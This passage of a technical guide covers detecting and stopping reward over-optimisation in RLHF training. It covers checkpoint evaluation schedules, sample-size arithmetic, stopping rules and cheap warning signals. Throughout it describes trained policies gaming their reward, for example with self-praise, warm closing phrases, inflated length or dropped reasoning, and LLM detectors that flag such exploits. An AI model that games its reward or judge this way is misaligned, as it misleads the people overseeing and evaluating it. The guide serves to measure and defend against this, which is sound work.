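| Gold judge, or a held-out reward model | Every 20 steps, 30 in all | 1,000 | $405 with the judge |
| Second judge from another family, comparing responses with a fixed baseline and without a rubric | Five around the suspected peak, plus the last | 1,000, in both orders | $162 |
| New human raters | The suspected peak, an earlier checkpoint and the last | 200 | $360 to $1,800 |

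(The second row assumes $0.0135 per call. The number of prompts each comparison really needs is the subject of the next section.)

The whole schedule costs about $930 to $2,400, whereas one human judgement on every prompt at all 30 checkpoints would cost $18,000 to $90,000. The second judge and the raters can work from saved checkpoints, so training can continue while they work.

The last checkpoint belongs in the sample even if the gold score peaked long before, because people may find that the judge lowered the score for a harmless change of style. If the gold score never peaked, the last checkpoint is the most important one to check, because the gold score in Liu and colleagues' runs kept rising while the policy exploited the judge. The earlier checkpoint is there in case the gold score starts falling only after quality has declined.

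In a long or expensive run, the team should do a small human check about halfway through rather than wait for the judge's scores to peak. The check can reveal that the judge is overrating the model's outputs while there is still time to change the reward.

### When the tiers disagree

Some disagreements between evaluators can come from different prompts, a changed length limit or a difference smaller than the margin of error. Once the team has ruled these out, the best next step is to read the responses that the evaluators disagree about. In another of Li's experiments, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's own score ignored. Somebody had to decide whether the habit mattered, which more judgements would not have settled.

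If the gold judge rates the late checkpoint higher but human raters prefer an earlier one, the team should usually keep the earlier one, because the policy has probably learned to exploit the judge. If the raters can't check the responses, a specialist should review the disputed ones before the team decides.

Disagreement is harder to interpret when people prefer the late checkpoint and the LLM judge rates the earlier one higher. The policy may have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, or the judge may give lower scores to its new style. The human panel's error rate on prompts with known answers helps distinguish these two explanations.

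Two judges may also disagree because only one uses the rubric, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. The team then needs to find out what the rubric leaves out, for example by having the second judge rate accuracy, relevance and conciseness separately. If the team adds the missing criteria to the gold rubric, it should regrade the saved responses from every checkpoint so that scores remain comparable along the curve.

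Averaging the scores is a poor way to settle a disagreement. Suppose quality has fallen by 4 points. One judge's scores show this correctly, but another judge overrates the late checkpoint by 10 points, so its scores show a gain of 6. The average is a gain of 1 point, and the team would continue a run that was getting worse.

If the disagreement can't be resolved in time, the safer choice is the last checkpoint at which all the evaluators still agreed that quality was rising. According to the formula for the gold curve, stopping somewhat early loses little quality, and the team can switch to the later checkpoint if a specialist review supports it.

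## How often to measure, and a rule for stopping

Gold scores are noisy, so a team that makes up its mind during the run can easily stop at the first bad reading, or explain away a real fall because it hopes for a better model. It's safer to settle the whole procedure before the run starts:

1. Choose the prompts. One set should resemble the training prompts and another should not. Put a third set aside until the end.
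2. Fix the baseline that every checkpoint competes against, along with the judges, their instructions and the sampling settings.
3. Write down the stopping rule, including how many readings to average, how large a fall counts, and the last step the budget allows.
4. Measure the gold score every 20 to 25 steps, and save every measured checkpoint together with its responses.
5. Average the latest three readings to smooth the curve.
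6. When the average has fallen far enough below its best value, check the fall on new prompts, then stop.
7. Return to the best checkpoint and score it on the prompts set aside in step 1.

The familiar and unfamiliar prompts need separate curves because the decline can be much steeper on unfamiliar ones, as the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues suggest. Pooling the two can hide much of a decline on one kind of prompt if scores on the other stay flat.

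### How often to measure

The interval of 20 to 25 steps comes from the 2026 experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues. The gold curve is so flat near its peak that finding the peak doesn't require such short intervals. If the gold score peaks at step 240 and follows the formula of Gao and colleagues, any checkpoint between about steps 190 and 290 keeps 98% of the gain. Frequent readings help mainly by giving the team more data to average and letting a stopping rule react sooner.

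*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing platform that runs RLHF jobs for several customers and stops a job after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score. Measuring every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing time, and measuring every 15% saved 10%. Measuring every 30% saved less than 1%, because most runs were nearly over before the second fall appeared.

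In a 600-step run, 5% is 30 steps, so the intervals in the 2026 experiments are already at the short end of that range. An LLM judge costs about $13.50 per reading, so a team using one has little reason to measure less often. A team that can only afford human raters has to accept long intervals and can't use a rule that needs many readings.

### How many comparisons a reading needs

Suppose a team compares two checkpoints by their win rates against the baseline, both near 50%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each checkpoint answers its own random sample of prompts, the number of comparisons per checkpoint is

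n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here 0.25 is the variance of a single win-or-loss verdict, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and 80% targets. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many comparisons. A 5-point difference takes about 1,570 comparisons per checkpoint, and a 3-point difference takes about 4,360.

Giving both checkpoints the same prompts lowers this. Some prompts are easy to win and others hard, and when the team subtracts one checkpoint's result from the other's on each prompt, much of that variation cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic for language models. If the two checkpoints' results have a correlation of ρ across prompts, the required number falls by a factor of 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, it halves. (Miller's worked example gives a saving of a third at that correlation,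 but his formula gives a half.)

Luck in sampling limits the correlation, since a checkpoint might write a good response to a prompt on one attempt and a poor one on the next. In another of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts. One third of the variance then comes from differences between prompts and two thirds from luck in the response, so even two checkpoints with identical chances on every prompt would have a correlation of only 1/3. Averaging the scores of several responses to each prompt reduces the effect of luck. The numbers below use Miller's assumption about difficulty.

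| True difference | Separate prompts: comparisons per checkpoint | Same prompts, one response each | Same prompts, four responses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,811 | 6,541 prompts | 1,635 prompts |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 2,907 prompts | 727 prompts |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 1,047 prompts | 262 prompts |
| 10 points | 392 | 262 prompts | 65 prompts |

The last column needs as many judgements as the one before it, because each prompt now needs four. Using four judgements per prompt helps when good prompts are scarcer than judgements, as expert-written prompts often are.

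Averaging neighbouring checkpoints has a similar effect and needs no extra measurements. Three readings on the same prompts give three responses per prompt, and on these assumptions 969 prompts are then enough to detect a 3-point difference between the averages of two separate groups of three checkpoints. A team with 1,000 prompts can therefore just about detect a 3-point difference between two such averages, but it can't trust one between two single readings.

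Rubric scores usually need fewer prompts than win rates. A win-or-loss verdict has a standard deviation of 50 points. If rubric scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across prompts, they need only a quarter of the prompts listed in the table.

Choosing between two final candidates takes fewer comparisons if they are compared directly with each other than if each is compared with the baseline. If preferences depend only on the difference between two quality scores, a checkpoint that does 3 points better against the baseline also wins about 53% of direct comparisons. Detecting that difference takes about 2,180 comparisons in total, instead of 4,360 for each candidate. Measuring a whole curve still requires the fixed baseline.

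The most common mistake that makes a reading look more precise than it is is treating related prompts as independent. When Miller analysed Anthropic models on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Four responses to the same prompt are related in the same way, so the team should average them before calculating the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the reported error is half the correct one, the team needs four times as many prompts as it thinks.

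Miller also warns against lowering the policy's temperature to make its responses less random. In his true-or-false example, setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness within each prompt but triples the variance between prompts, because the policy then either always succeeds or always fails on a given prompt. Lowering the temperature also means measuring a model that behaves differently from the one users will get. Setting a judge's temperature to zero is still sensible.

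### Why consecutive declines mislead

The simplest stopping rule is to stop after k consecutive declines. On a true plateau with independent noise, all (k + 1)! orderings of k + 1 readings are equally likely, and only one of them declines at every step. The chance that a given set of k + 1 consecutive readings triggers the rule is therefore 1/6 for k = 2, 1/24 for k = 3 and 1/120 for k = 4.

A long plateau gives the rule many chances to fire. The table shows the probability that it fires at least once.

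| Readings on the plateau | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 23% | 4% |
| 20 | 97% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 64% | 17% |

More prompts don't help, because the rule ignores the size of each decline. Two declines of a hundredth of a point count as much as two of five points.

Smoothing the curve first makes matters worse, because consecutive declines become more likely on a plateau. Each new three-reading average adds the newest reading and drops the one from three readings earlier, so it falls whenever the new reading is lower than the one it replaces. The next change depends on a different pair of readings. On a plateau, the probability of two consecutive declines is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in the smoothed curve, compared with 1/6 in the raw curve. For three consecutive declines, it is 1/8, compared with 1/24.

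The results in *EvalStop* look much better than this. With k = 2, 98% of the runs that the rule stopped were over-optimising, and the rule caught 99% of all over-optimising runs. It stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs. But in the simulator, the scores of healthy runs kept rising until the end, apart from noise, and each run had only about six readings. If those scores had been flat, six readings would have set off the rule 52% of the time.

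The rule also performed worse as noise increased. Zhang and colleagues made the over-optimising runs fall by 0.10 to 0.30 from their peak and set the noise separately. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the share of correct stops fell to 91%. At 0.12, it was 81%, and the rule missed 30% of the over-optimising runs. Raising k didn't solve this, because readings came every 15% of a run and too few remained after the peak. Out of 200 jobs, the rule stopped 93 with k = 2, 57 with k = 3 and 2 with k = 4.

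Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic curves and independent noise, and say the main validation still missing is a test on real training records. The simulation is more convincing as a comparison between signals. Stopping when the training loss plateaued caught only 38% of over-optimising runs and ended 25% of healthy ones, because in the simulator the loss levels off at about the same time in both kinds of run.

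### A minimum drop from the best reading

A better rule is to stop when the score falls more than a fixed margin below its best so far. The margin depends on s, the standard deviation of the score when the model hasn't changed. A team can measure s by sampling several fresh batches of responses to the same prompts from one checkpoint and grading each batch. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them must be noise.

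The margin has to be surprisingly large, because the best reading is partly due to luck. On a plateau, a false alarm requires the gap between the highest and lowest readings to exceed the margin. With 30 readings, that gap exceeds 5s about 10% of the time, and the highest reading comes before the lowest in half of those cases. A margin of 5s therefore gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% for the whole run. With a margin of 4s, the rate is at least 26%.

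Smoothing by averaging three readings reduces the standard deviation to s/√3, so the rule's margin can shrink to 5s/√3, or about 2.9s. For win rates on 1,000 prompts, s is about 1.3 points under Miller's assumption about difficulty, which gives a margin of 3.7 points.

Neighbouring checkpoints also differ slightly in ways that regrading a single checkpoint won't reveal. If readings from early in the run scatter around the upward trend more than s predicts, the team should use that larger scatter in place of s.

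### Both rules on one run

The individual readings in the trace below are invented, but they follow the medical run by Yang and colleagues, in which the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% late in training. Suppose regrading one checkpoint gave s = 0.5 points, so the margin for the three-reading average is about 1.5 points.

| Step | Gold score (%) | Average of last three |
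|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.6 | – |
| 140 | 29.3 | – |
| 160 | 29.1 | 29.3 |
| 180 | 30.2 | 29.5 |
| 200 | 30.6 | 30.0 |
| 220 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| 240 | 31.2 | 30.7 |
| 260 | 30.7 | 30.8 |
| 280 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| 300 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| 320 | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| 340 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| 360 | 29.2 | 29.8 |
| 380 | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| 400 | 28.6 | 29.1 |
| 420 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| 440 | 28.1 | 28.4 |

Stopping after two consecutive declines ends the run at step 160, after the score has fallen by a total of half a point. The team would keep the checkpoint from step 120 and miss the better ones that come later. Requiring three consecutive declines avoids that mistake but delays the stop until step 440, because small rises at steps 280, 340 and 380 reset the count.

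The minimum-drop rule stops at step 400, when the average is 1.8 points below its best value of 30.9. That best average covers steps 240 to 280, so the team returns to the middle checkpoint, from step 260. It has spent 140 steps of training beyond that checkpoint, but it keeps a model from near the top of the curve. (Two declines in the smoothed column would have stopped this run sooner, at step 320, but on a plateau that rule fires far too often.)

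Before acting on the alarm, the team should compare the checkpoints from steps 260 and 400 on prompts that weren't used to trigger it. Training can continue during this check. If the drop disappears on the new prompts, the run has lost nothing and the team resumes applying the stopping rule. The check also allows a smaller margin, since a false alarm then requires only one extra evaluation.

The rule still needs a step limit, because it should almost never trigger on a true plateau, and the score may keep rising to the end of a run that exploits flaws in the gold signal. Reaching the limit should prompt the same human check as triggering the rule.

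### Why the chosen checkpoint looks too good

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours checkpoints that were lucky. If 10 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score is on average 1.5 standard errors above their true score, rising to 1.9 for 20 checkpoints and 2.0 for 30. With 1,000 separate comparisons per checkpoint, one standard error is 1.6 points, so the best of 10 looks about 2.4 points better than it is. If the checkpoints are compared on the same prompts, only the error that differs between checkpoints matters, and the excess is about 2 points.

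The highest-scoring checkpoint is still a reasonable choice, and choosing by the smoothed curve makes the choice depend less on luck. But the checkpoint's score is too high to report, and any improvement claimed over the last model will be too high by the same amount. If the team also picks the best of several runs, the inflation grows.

The remedy is to use the prompts set aside at the start, which only the chosen checkpoint and the model it will replace should answer, once each. If the result is disappointing and the team tries another checkpoint on the same prompts, those prompts become part of the selection and can no longer give an unbiased estimate. Ideally the final evaluation also uses a different judge or new human raters, because new prompts correct for luck but not for errors in the gold judge that the policy has learned to exploit.

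Comparing every checkpoint with every other creates a similar problem. Thirty checkpoints make 435 pairs, and if all the checkpoints were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would still show a difference in about 22 pairs. *evalci* (2026), an open Python library, corrects for this across all the pairs, including those a team might not report. It can also calculate in advance how many prompts a comparison needs.

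### Stopping at a set level of training reward

A team that trains many similar policies may want to use what it learned from one run to limit the next. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for what they call a proxy point, the level of training reward beyond which quality falls. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. The reward combined a score for overlap in wording with a reference reply and a score for having the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold signal was an average of other text metrics.

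Each score had its own proxy point, which complicates ordinary early stopping. Suppose the wording score stops being useful at step 300 and the intent score at step 600. Stopping at step 300 gives up further gains in intent, but continuing to step 600 over-optimises wording for 300 steps. The proxy points also shifted when both scores rose together, so finding each one separately wasn't enough.

Moskovitz and colleagues therefore changed the objective. Their most successful method trains the policy to bring each score to its proxy point and otherwise stay as close as possible to the initial model. A score's weight rises when the score is below that target and falls when it is above, and the weight can turn negative. The method gave better results than ordinary PPO and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting both targets 10% too low made quality level off sooner,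 and setting them 10% too high brought over-optimisation back.

Finding the targets took 10 earlier runs and repeated use of the gold signal. A second method searched for them during a single run, but the researchers caution that the range of good targets was small enough that the search could have started near one by chance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the idea to a reward model based on a language model and, as a precaution, used the lowest threshold from several runs.

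A training-reward threshold is specific to one reward model, so it becomes useless when the team retrains that model. It may also shift with a new policy or mix of prompts. A threshold from a previous run is therefore best used to trigger an extra gold reading.

### Stopping with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that provably avoids any fall in true quality. The rule doesn't need a gold score during the run, but it needs an upper limit on how wrong the training reward can be.

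They worked with small artificial environments, such as a grid that an agent crosses one square at a time. A reward function there is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state. Such a list is a vector, so two reward functions have an angle between them, and at an angle of zero they rank all policies identically. Let θ be the largest angle that the developers think possible between the training reward and the true reward. The rule is to stop as soon as

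gain in training reward / change in behaviour < sin θ × length of the training reward's vector

The change in behaviour is the distance between the old and new policies' frequencies of taking each action in each state. The length of the vector is the greatest possible gain per unit of change. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is one half, so training stops once an update gains less than half that maximum per unit of change.

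The update that raises the training reward fastest points in the same direction as that reward. Later updates have to turn away from it because the policy has reached limits on what it can do. An update at 65 degrees to the training reward still raises it a little. But if the true reward is 30 degrees from the training reward on the far side, it is 95 degrees from the update, and an update lowers any reward more than 90 degrees away. The rule stops training before any reward within θ of the training reward could start to fall.

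Across about 30,000 data points from these environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and never with it. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because the rule guards against the worst possible true reward and the actual one is usually better. The loss was smaller when θ was small. But if the developers set θ too low, the guarantee fails and true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule.

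For a language model, every partial response is a separate state, so rough sampling is the only way to record behaviour in this form. The angle is just as hard to establish. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with expert judgements, but a reward model may look accurate on ordinary responses and be badly wrong on those training will produce. Their result is more useful as an explanation of what a guarantee would require than as a stopping rule for an RLHF run.

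### A limit on steps

The simplest rule is to limit the number of steps, as DeepSeek did when it trained its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. Most of it used rewards that a program could calculate, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek added general instructions and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that more steps with a preference reward model could lead to reward hacking.

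Those 400 steps seem to have been enough for a large improvement. The score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark with an LLM judge, rose from 75.6 for the previous version to 92.3 for the final model. But DeepSeek had built its helpfulness reward model from comparisons that another of its models made using ArenaHard's judging instructions. Part of the gain may therefore reflect the criteria used in the training reward, which makes the benchmark weaker evidence here than it would be for a model trained differently.

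A step limit takes no extra work to apply, and placing the risky reward at the end of training limits the damage. But the right number of steps depends on the reward model, the learning rate and the policy, so a team can't copy DeepSeek's 400. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a rule that ended every RLHF job at 65% of its planned length cut short about two thirds of the healthy ones. A step limit makes most sense when it comes from the team's own earlier runs and the team can take only a few gold readings.

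### After the stop

Once a team has stopped the run and scored the best checkpoint on the reserved prompts, it can accept the result, collect new comparisons or repair the reward.

Accepting the result is often right. If the chosen checkpoint meets the release standard, another round is worthwhile only if the expected improvement justifies the extra labels and computing time, and every new run risks over-optimisation. If the checkpoint barely beats the initial model, the reward was probably poor from the start, and a better stopping rule won't help.

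Collecting new comparisons makes sense when the reward model fails on kinds of response missing from its training data. People can compare responses from checkpoints saved near the gold peak with responses to the same prompts from checkpoints saved well after it, especially where the training reward scored the later response higher. These pairs contain the reward model's errors that the policy learned to exploit. The team then trains a new reward model on the old and new comparisons. The results of Wolf and colleagues suggest restarting the policy from the initial model at that point.

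Repairing the reward is the better choice when it comes from an LLM judge or a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' results support using a stronger training judge. If the rubric omits accuracy or relevance, someone has to add them. Some repairs only delay the decline. Yang and colleagues left out about half of each rubric at random, which raised the late gold score of their 8-billion-parameter science policy by 7 points but its peak by only 2.3. A team that returns to its best checkpoint anyway would gain little from a slower decline.

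The team should test a repaired reward before starting another run with it. Kim and colleagues measured over-optimisation directly by scoring 1,024 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems with each reward model, which took more than 500,000 evaluations per model. A first test on the saved responses takes far less computation. The repaired reward should score the checkpoint from the gold peak above the late checkpoint that the old reward scored higher. If it doesn't, the fault is still there. Even if the reward passes, the next policy could exploit a different fault, so the new run needs its own gold readings. It also needs a new gold judge if the team used the old one to decide what to repair.

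## Cheaper warning signs between gold measurements

A team that relies on a human panel may have to train for hundreds of steps between gold measurements. During those steps, it can watch signals that need no gold evaluator, such as the policy's own probabilities, the training logs or response length. These are useful only if they predict what a gold signal would show.

### The policy's own probabilities

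For runs that train on rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure called the self-internalisation gap. During training, the policy's prompt contains only the question. If the policy is learning to meet the criteria, its ordinary responses should come to resemble the ones it writes with the rubric in its prompt. At each checkpoint, the researchers

1. put the rubric in the policy's prompt, with an instruction to follow the criteria without mentioning them, and sampled ten responses to each of 300 questions;
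2. computed the policy's average log probability per token for each response, with the rubric still in the prompt;
3. computed it again for the same response without the rubric;
4. averaged the difference over all 3,000 responses.

gap = average of (log probability per token without the rubric − log probability per token with it)

Here are two invented checkpoints:

- Step 100: −0.95 − (−0.60) = −0.35
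- Step 200: −0.72 − (−0.58) = −0.14

The rubric makes a typical token about 1.4 times as probable at step 100 (e^0.35), but only 1.15 times as probable at step 200. The gap rises towards zero as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric requires.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. That is a fairly easy test, because any two curves that climb steeply and then level off will correlate strongly. The position of the peak matters more for deciding when to stop. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training reward peaked at the last checkpoint or one measurement earlier.

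A hundred steps is about a fifth of a run, but an error of that size may lower the gold reward only slightly because the gold curve is fairly flat near its peak. With the weak training judge and medical questions, the gap indicated the same checkpoint as the panel for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and one 75 steps too early for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Stopping at the checkpoints indicated by the gap would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward.

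The gap could also close because training made the responses written with the rubric worse, until they matched the ordinary ones. To rule this out, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade those responses at ten checkpoints of each weak-judge run. The responses' scores stayed high and steady, averaging 0.81 in medicine and 0.67 in science. The initial model scored 0.75 and 0.65 with the rubric in its prompt, higher than any trained checkpoint scored without it. Longer responses don't explain the result either, since responses grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

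However, the gap can't measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet the panel preferred the initial model when judging without the rubric. The evidence is also limited to one model family and one run per configuration.

### Outliers inside a reward model

Before a reward model scores a response, it represents the response as a list of numbers, or a point in a "latent space". An over-optimised policy may write responses that are represented by points far from those of anything the initial model wrote. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this as a warning sign.

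InfoRM is a reward model trained to keep only the information that helps predict people's preferences. Its objective is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, S its representation, Y the human preference and I mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A larger β makes the model discard more. The researchers then calculate a Cluster Separation Index:

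1. Group the policy's responses into clusters in InfoRM's latent space.
2. Measure the distance dᵢ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest response from the initial model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, |Cᵢ|, and add up the results.

index = Σ |Cᵢ| dᵢ

If all 1,000 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200. If 100 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, it rises to 180 + 500 = 680. The index also grows with the number of responses, so every checkpoint needs the same number of responses.

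In a run trained on an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. InfoRM can therefore monitor a run in which another model supplies the reward. But the index works only in InfoRM's latent space, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's space were only weakly related to over-optimisation. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay, and they tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

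A later paper by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, largely replaces the index. They found that the index's straight-line distance separates exploiting responses from normal ones poorly, while Mahalanobis distance does much better. Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as larger if the initial model's responses vary little in that direction. The new measure is the share of responses that lie further out than 99% of the initial model's responses should, so it starts near 1%. In tests with four language models, it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs that used an ordinary reward model. Those policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, also fell late in training.

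GPT-4 also decided which responses counted as exploits, using a list of faults such as excessive caution, repetition and missing the point of the request. A fluent answer with invented facts might not stand out in the same way. InfoRM learns from human comparisons, so a bias that most labellers share could survive its filter. However, policies trained on InfoRM did write shorter answers than those trained on an ordinary reward model.

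The 2025 paper recommends penalising Mahalanobis distance during training as well, which improved the policies, but a team that does this can no longer use the distance as an independent warning.

### Dating the start of exploitation

To test a warning sign properly, researchers need to know when exploitation began, which nobody knows in an ordinary run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* solves this with CHERRL, the test environment described earlier that adds a 0.5-point bonus for a chosen feature. The researchers also record the score without the bonus, called the clean score.

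They define the onset of exploitation as the first step at which two measures, each averaged over five steps, both reach a threshold:

- the difference between the average training score and the average clean score;
- the share of top-scoring responses that have the feature.

Because the bonus is 0.5, a difference of 0.10 means 20% of all responses have the feature. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers tried 12 combinations, with differences from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They took the most common result as the onset.

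| Rewarded feature | Training data | Onset | Range across thresholds | Log-reading agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | Medical | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

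All six runs started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, but a step limit that was safe for one bias would have been far too late for another. In every run except the one with the fixed format, the feature spread rapidly within 100 steps of its onset. A team that runs a human evaluation every 300 steps could miss the whole change.

General benchmarks can miss the problem too. After training on instructions, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, and several other exploited policies barely dropped. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores for some of the same features.

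### An agent that reads the logs

The last column of the table comes from an LLM agent that looks for exploitation in the training logs. The logs contain the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. The agent compares early responses with late ones, guesses which feature the policy has learned to exploit, and writes code to count it at different steps. It then examines the steps where the count rises.

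Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per run. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by 33 steps with the same underlying model and by about 45 with Claude Sonnet or Opus. A simpler monitor read three responses at each of 16 steps without comparing the steps, and it missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. A single response full of friendly phrases looks harmless, so the exploit is easier to see by comparing responses over time.

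These results don't show that the agent would work as a live alarm. It read complete logs, including the final steps, where the exploit is obvious. During a run, it would have to notice the feature while it was still rare. All six test runs contained an exploit, so its false-alarm rate on runs without one is unknown. One comparison agent, Claude Code with Claude Haiku, blamed growing length at step 158 in a run where the real exploit began at step 460. The planted features were also easy to count, unlike a gradual loss of accuracy.

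The agent is more clearly useful after the gold score has fallen, when the team wants to know what the policy is exploiting and when it started. The agent sometimes estimated the start well but named the wrong feature, so somebody should read the responses it cites.

### Response length

Response length takes no extra computation to record, and it often grows when a policy exploits its reward. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter policy's average Arena-Hard response doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under a standard algorithm. A version that scaled the reward to discourage unnecessary length raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8 with responses of 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra text was probably unnecessary.

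A reward that stays fixed throughout training seems especially easy to exploit with longer responses. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared two otherwise matched runs, and mean length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens with a fixed reward, but only from 553 to 648 when the researchers kept refitting the reward during training.

However, longer responses don't prove that quality has fallen. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, responses became 2.8 times as long while the panel's score rose. But the growth in length was a good reason to look more closely, given what the panel found without the rubric.

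A sudden fall in length deserves attention too. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about two research ideas and pick the better one. Late in training, its responses became very long and its reward dropped. The responses then shrank to nine tokens and the reward recovered, so the reward curve appeared to show only a brief setback. In fact, the model had stopped reasoning and gave only the answer.

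### Output entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a choice with probabilities of 99% and 1% has about 0.06. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to failures in reinforcement learning, describes runs in which entropy falls from 0.4 to below 0.05 and the policy writes the same response every time. The responses then all get the same reward, so the policy has little left to learn from.

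Some fall in entropy is normal, because a policy that has found good answers should become more confident. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, counts a fall as a problem only when it lasts and the reward has stopped rising. The researchers then return to the last checkpoint before the fall. This rule suits a run that has stopped exploring too early, but it would miss ordinary over-optimisation, in which the reward is still rising.

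High entropy isn't a sign of safety either. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) finds that measures to prevent entropy from collapsing can push it so high that learning stalls. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, rewarding varied output didn't reliably prevent over-optimisation and was associated with its onset. Entropy is therefore worth logging mainly to catch broken runs, and is a weak indicator of whether a stable run has passed its gold peak.

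### Reading samples with a model's help

Reading a few dozen random responses is still the best simple check, because a person may notice a fault that nobody thought to measure. People can also agree on what they find. In CHERRL, five authors independently rated how strongly 120 responses showed a named feature, and at least four of them gave the same rating for 84% of the responses. They didn't know which training step each response came from, but they were told which feature to look for, which makes the task much easier.

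A language model can read far more. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 5,000 examples of exploiting and clean behaviour. Given one of each, the best detector rated the exploit as more suspicious 96% of the time. False alarm rates ranged from 2% of clean responses for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Four of the stronger models were 11 to 16 points less accurate on long tasks with tools than on other material.

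Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 3.5% of clean responses. If 2% of 1,000 responses are exploits, it flags 18 exploits and 34 clean responses. The share of responses flagged is more informative than any single flag, because it would rise from 5.2% to 20.8% if exploits grew from 2% to 20% of responses.

A detector of this kind is an LLM judge given a different question, and Liu and colleagues' gold judge missed a known exploit even when its instructions targeted that exploit.

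### What to do with a warning

A warning should prompt an extra gold measurement, and the decision to stop should depend on the result. The team can set its warning thresholds using an earlier run with a gold curve and saved checkpoints. It can calculate each signal at those checkpoints and see how far before or after the gold peak the signal changed. If a signal stayed flat through a clear fall in the gold score, the team has little reason to watch it in the next run.

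Watching several signals makes false alarms more common. If five independent signals each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%. A false alarm matters little when an LLM judge does the extra gold measurement, but a team that uses a human panel might first read some responses or ask an LLM judge before convening it.

Scheduled gold measurements are still worth taking when no warning appears. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their gap against a panel of judges, Miao and colleagues relied on GPT-4, and CHERRL dates exploitation using a clean score that also comes from a judge. None of these tests shows that a warning sign can detect a fault that its reference missed.
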